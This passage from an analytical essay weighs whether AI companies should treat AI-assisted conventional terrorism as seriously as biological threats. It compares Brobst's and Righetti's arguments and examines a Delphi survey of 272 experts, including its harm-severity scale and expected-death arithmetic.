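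Two comparisons illustrate how much deadlier conventional attacks could become. By Brobst's figures, the Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing 168, while the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks 130. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. In another example, militants capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, then use AI to translate the manual into their own language. The gun helps them win more fights and capture more weapons.

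Brobst wants companies to give conventional threats similar importance to weapons of mass destruction, while continuing to guard against both. He wants them to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to review how probable each threat is as well as how large. He also wants them to work with police and intelligence agencies to find suspicious accounts, and to restrict help with military manuals and replacement parts. He warns that a major AI-assisted attack could bring heavy-handed regulation.

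The paired attacks are suggestive, but they probably overstate what better information can do. The Oklahoma City bomb weighed thousands of pounds, and an AI model can explain such a bomb but cannot supply the materials. Brobst also acknowledges that ISIS supporters have so far used AI mostly for propaganda. His argument that small improvements could add up is stronger, because there are so many conventional attacks for AI to improve.

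### What the two sides disagree about

The disagreement is less about principle than it seems. OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, and its treatment of nuclear weapons reflects both. A nuclear bomb could match the death toll of many pathogens, but OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats, partly because a bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot cannot provide.

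The ranking depends largely on how many deaths AI would add to each kind of attack. In Righetti's first biological scenario, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, while the expert reviewers' estimates imply about 2,000. Suppose a safeguard against biological attacks and one against conventional attacks cost the same and remove the same fraction of the harm AI adds. The conventional safeguard then ranks higher only if AI adds more than 12,000 conventional deaths a year by Righetti's estimate, or more than 2,000 by the experts'. Terrorists now kill thousands of people a year in total, so AI would have to multiply that toll to exceed the first figure, but a much smaller increase could exceed the second. A heavier tail for epidemics would raise both figures.

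The two sides also rely on different assumptions about safeguards. Brobst accepts that much of the information he wants companies to restrict is available elsewhere, but argues that people are more likely to use it when it is easy to get. Refusals could then prevent some attacks, though they will prevent few if attackers simply turn to a search engine or a downloadable model. If safeguards prevent 40% of the biological deaths AI would add and 10% of the conventional ones, as in the worked example, AI would have to add four times as many conventional deaths for the safeguards to prevent equal numbers of each. That would be 48,000 conventional deaths a year by Righetti's estimate or 8,000 by the experts'. Nobody has measured either percentage. Brobst's proposal to look for suspicious accounts avoids much of this difficulty, because it could also catch someone planning a biological attack.

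Brobst's complaint that companies do relatively little about conventional threats does not depend on how heavy the tail is. If the first specialists a company hires in any area do the most good, the next hire may prevent more deaths by working on neglected conventional threats, even when most of the total harm comes from pandemics. Someone who believes the tail is very heavy could agree with him about that hire and still want the larger team to work on biology.

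### What 272 experts expect

Both sides can cite results from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was to occur by 2030.

For AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, the surveyed experts gave the catastrophic level an average probability of 21%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Across the 24 risks in the survey, they also put substantial probability on the middle levels. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that the experts were unsure how bad the harm would be rather than whether it would occur.

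The 21% fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. This 43% reduction is close to the 40% invented for the worst-case safeguard, but it is poor evidence for it because the survey did not specify the measures, and each expert may have imagined a different set. Saeri and colleagues also note that the risks with the highest starting probabilities had the most room to fall.

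The scale itself, which MIT FutureTech has published, covers ten kinds of harm. Two of them are enough to show how coarse it is.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
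| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The survey can show that experts take both middling and enormous harm seriously, but not how much harm they expect above the thresholds that companies and laws use, because its levels don't match those thresholds. The state laws' threshold of 50 deaths falls in the middle of the substantial level, while their $1 billion threshold falls in the severe level. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of deaths is also in the severe level, which includes both attacks that kill a few hundred people and attacks that kill 900,000. The survey has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

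The catastrophic level combines outcomes that differ even more. At $14.2 million per life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, while a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion. The expected harm would be $4.2 billion a year, or about 300 deaths, if every outcome in the 21% were a loss of exactly $100 billion, and 42,000 deaths a year if every outcome killed exactly a million people. The level also includes the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state, and experts had to rate each outcome by the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* introduced the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but the answers don't support that claim.

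A comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that many of the experts were thinking of something other than epidemics. That survey's median estimate for a more capable AI was a 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or about 7% over five years, for a death toll only a tenth as high. The format may also have inflated small probabilities, because someone dividing 100 points among five levels may hesitate to give any level less than one. Righetti's estimate without further AI help, 0.15% a year, comes to less than one point over five years, but even with the pragmatic measures, none of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe below 5%.

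Nobody can calculate a tail index from the 21% either, because it combines how often attacks happen with how large they are. If it referred only to deaths, and attacks followed a Pareto distribution with a minimum of ten deaths, the tail index would be about 0.67 with 500 attacks in the five years, but about 0.27 with only five. The scale also has no level above a million deaths, so the answers provide no information about the ceiling. To estimate the tail, a survey would have to ask experts how many attacks they expect, and ask about deaths separately from money, with several thresholds between 100 and 100 million deaths.
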